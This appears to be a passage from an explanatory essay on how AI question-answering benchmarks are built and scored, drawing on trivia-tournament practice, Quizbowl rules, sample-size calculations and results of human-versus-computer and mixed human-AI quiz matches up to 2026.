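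To see what such agreement implies, suppose a typical model gets 40% of the facts right in short answers and 35% in long ones, and the two agree on 75%. It is then right both times on 25% of the facts, right only in the short answer on 15%, and right only in the long one on 10%. The long answer has a 63% chance (25/40) of being right if the short one was right, and a 17% chance (10/60) if it was wrong. The short answer is therefore a useful guide, but in long answers the model still gets wrong more than a third of the facts it got right in short ones.

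Accuracy in the long replies fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once makes recall harder. But the model that wrote the questions also chose their order, so the later ones may have asked about more obscure details. Right and wrong answers also tended to come in runs, but this would happen even if no answer affected the next, because half of the topics came from much-viewed Wikipedia pages and half from little-viewed ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* likewise found that longer responses contain a smaller share of correct claims, but that errors had only a weak and brief effect on later claims.

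Agreement did not improve with size among these 16 models, though all of them were small by current standards. The study also compares facts within each model, so it doesn't test whether the model with the best quiz score writes the most accurate long answers. Gemini 3 Pro's large lead on SimpleQA disappeared in HalluHard, which suggests that the model with the best quiz score often doesn't.

### A tournament without the safeguards

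Boyd-Graber and Börschinger argue that a question-answering benchmark is already a trivia tournament. In both cases the organisers write or buy questions, keep them secret until the test, collect answers and declare a winner. Afterwards, people use the questions to train for the next test. Quiz organisers have spent decades learning how to make the result fair, but Boyd-Graber and Börschinger think researchers have ignored those lessons.

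One lesson is to play-test the questions by answering them as a contestant would. A question in SQuAD, a well-known reading test, begins "Along with Canada and the United Kingdom, what country". Anyone who tries it soon notices that they can find the answer, Australia, by searching the passage for the other two countries, without understanding the rest of the question. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger want everyone who writes a benchmark to play it and keep score.

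Quiz writers also specify what kind of answer they want and which variants count. For a physics question about potential energy, the judge must accept "electrical potential energy", ask for more detail if a player says only "energy", and reject "potential".

No list of acceptable answers is complete, so tournaments let players protest. If the staff can't settle a dispute, someone writes a summary that both sides accept, and outside experts rule on it without knowing who is involved. A *Jeopardy!* contestant who said "Samuel Clemens" instead of "Mark Twain" would get the points, but a system that gives the same answer on a benchmark may lose them and can't appeal.

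Such marking errors can affect a ranking. On SQuAD, one system led another by 98 to 94 on F1. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger read 100 of the cases where the leader did better and judged about two thirds of the wins spurious. In 56%, the two answers were essentially the same, in 7% the key lacked a correct answer, and in 5% the question was bad. Because F1 measures word overlap, it can even favour the worse answer. If the key is "majority", an answer of "a majority of all MEPs" scores 0.4, though it is just as good. On another question, an answer that left out essential context scored 0.57.

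One proposal is to create a new, smaller test set every year. All teams would submit their systems at the same time, the organisers would then publish the questions and answers, and teams could protest before anyone calculated the scores.

Language models now do much of the marking and can recognise that Clemens and Twain are the same person. In ul Islam and colleagues' study, the marking model agreed with a human on 92% of short answers. But marking models still can't be relied on to notice when the answer key is wrong, so people have to check the questions. *LiveBrowseComp* used separate groups to write, solve and review its questions. The reviewers also asked several language models for alternative answers, then checked by hand whether any fitted the question as well as the official one.

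### Which questions separate good systems?

A question helps rank two systems only if one of them is more likely to answer it correctly. Asking for the capital of Poland doesn't help if every system answers correctly, and neither does a question that every system gets wrong. The useful questions are the ones systems have a roughly even chance of getting right, which Boyd-Graber and Börschinger call "Goldilocks" questions. They warn that errors in the answer key may be most common among these questions, because people struggle with them too. Quiz editors therefore spend most of their time on the questions they expect to decide the tournament.

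To find out how many questions a benchmark needs, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger simulated contests between two systems with different accuracies. They looked for the smallest test on which the better system came out ahead 95% of the time. Only a share *ρ* of the questions counted, because the rest were too easy, too hard or faulty. If all of them counted, about 2,500 questions were enough. If only a quarter did, the test needed 15,000. (Their formula implies that the number grows in proportion to 1/*ρ*, which would give 10,000, but even that is more than twice the size of SimpleQA.)

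The number also depends on how close the systems are. If both are near 50% accuracy and differ by Δ, a standard approximation is

*N* ≈ (1.645/Δ)² / (2*ρ*).

When every question counts, 2,500 questions are enough to separate two systems that are 2.3 percentage points apart, but separating systems one point apart takes about 13,500. These figures assume that the two systems' results are independent. In practice, the systems answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones, so fewer questions are needed. For example, two independent systems at 50% accuracy would get different results on half of the questions. If they differ on only 20%, the number needed falls by 60%.

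Choosing difficult questions improves the ranking of systems but, as with SimpleQA, makes the score a poor estimate of everyday accuracy. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger also advise keeping some easy questions, because developers might otherwise not notice that a system can no longer answer something like "Who is buried in Grant's tomb?"

### How Quizbowl works

Quizbowl is an American team quiz for schools and universities that builds several levels of difficulty into each question. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Quizbowl*, give an example whose answer is *The Magic Flute*. The moderator reads the clues in this order:

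1. At the premiere, the librettist played a character who asks for a glass of wine as his dying wish.
2. That character has to ring some bells to summon his love.
3. A man who claims to have killed a serpent gets a padlock on his mouth for lying.
4. The hero, Tamino, must undergo a series of tests.
5. Mozart wrote the opera, and its title refers to an enchanted woodwind instrument.

Any player can interrupt the question but must then answer immediately. A right answer earns 10 points. Under the rules described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a team that interrupts and answers wrong loses 5 points and is shut out of the question, while the other team hears the remaining clues.

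Players therefore have to keep deciding whether they know enough. If the chance of being right is *p*, buzzing earns 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above one third. But waiting may earn more. Suppose a player has a 50% chance now, which makes a buzz worth 2.5 points, and will have a 90% chance after the next clue, when it would be worth 8.5. If there is a 40% chance that the opponents will answer correctly first, waiting is worth 0.6 × 8.5, or 5.1 points. If that chance is 80%, waiting is worth only 1.7, and the player should buzz now. (This leaves out the points that the opponents would gain.)

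A player who answers correctly after the first clue shows more knowledge than one who needs the last clue. On *Jeopardy!*, by contrast, everyone waits until the host has finished reading, and speed determines which of the players who know the answer gets to give it.

A Quizbowl score depends on both knowledge and judgment about when to answer, but researchers can measure the two separately. Rodriguez and colleagues used one program to propose answers and another to decide when to buzz. With the same proposed answers, a fixed confidence threshold scored −9.98 on their game measure and a neural network trained to time the buzz scored −1.01, a gain of almost nine points without any added knowledge. Perfect timing would have scored 2.19.

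### People against computers

Boyd-Graber's QANTA project at the University of Maryland has organised matches between people and computers since 2015. The table combines results from Rodriguez and colleagues, QANTA's *Competitions* and Carroll (2026), in *Can AI and People Play Nice?*

| Year | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Organisers of a US high school championship | Tie |
| 2015 | Ken Jennings | Computer won |
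| 2016 | Top Quizbowl players | People won 345–145 |
| 2017 | Top Quizbowl players | Computer won 260–215 |
| 2019 | Four *Jeopardy!* champions | People won 190–160 |

A single match is weak evidence of who is better. Roger Craig, one of the 2019 winners, thought his team would have won about 60% of repeated matches. The computer's mistakes are more informative. Carroll wrote that the system was at least as quick and accurate as the people on simple facts such as birth dates and melting points, but Craig said it sometimes failed on questions that needed lateral thinking. In 2017 an earlier version missed a question about SpaceX driving down the cost of rocket launches, a development only a few years old.

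Large language models then made computers more accurate than people. In 2024, GPT-4o won all four of its games at the MIT site, according to QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*, though the GRACE study of that year's matches found that it often interrupted too early. Carroll reported that by 2026, QANTA's system answered about 70% of a recent set of questions correctly, compared with 55% for people.

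In 2025 the organisers put people and AI on the same teams. Gor and colleagues studied 24 games in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents could buzz on their own, and 29.4% of their buzzes were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the humans'. When a question mentioned "a large-headed man with a multi-colored top hat", one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and its teammates immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, but they usually muted them too late. The organisers had chosen themes that exploited known weaknesses of AI or people, so these error rates may not apply to ordinary quizzes.

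In the bonus rounds, players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two agents, and then gave a final answer. Teams did better with AI than either people or AI alone. But when the two sides disagreed, the agents' stated confidence barely helped teams decide who was right. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent said carbon with 93% confidence, and another said nitrogen, the correct answer, with 87%. On a question about capital cities, AI suggestions of Bonn and Brussels drew teams away from the correct answer, Luxembourg City, according to QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*. Explanations that cited specific clues made people abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

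For 2026, QANTA announced questions that combine text with photographs, maps and diagrams. TRAILS's *QANTA 2026* gave the dates as 27 and 28 June.

### What a better quiz can repair

Careful editing and a right of appeal can remove most faulty questions and wrong rulings. New questions can keep models from succeeding by remembering old ones. Designers can also test judgment by letting players interrupt or by stating a penalty in advance, and test consistency by repeating questions.

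These repairs don't make the questions more like those people ask. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger concede that the trivia community doesn't understand what real users need to know. If an application has to handle ambiguous questions, they want its benchmark to include some and to reward a reply such as "did you mean...". But such a test no longer has one fixed answer to each question, so it loses some of the easy marking that makes quizzes attractive. The same trade-off applies to tests of long explanations or of advice that depends on the user's circumstances.

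Unlike most quizzes, the 2025 Quizbowl format also measures how well people use a system's answers. But its players were experts who received complete, carefully edited questions. Many of the people in Bean and colleagues' medical trial failed before they had a complete question to ask, because they didn't know which symptoms to mention.
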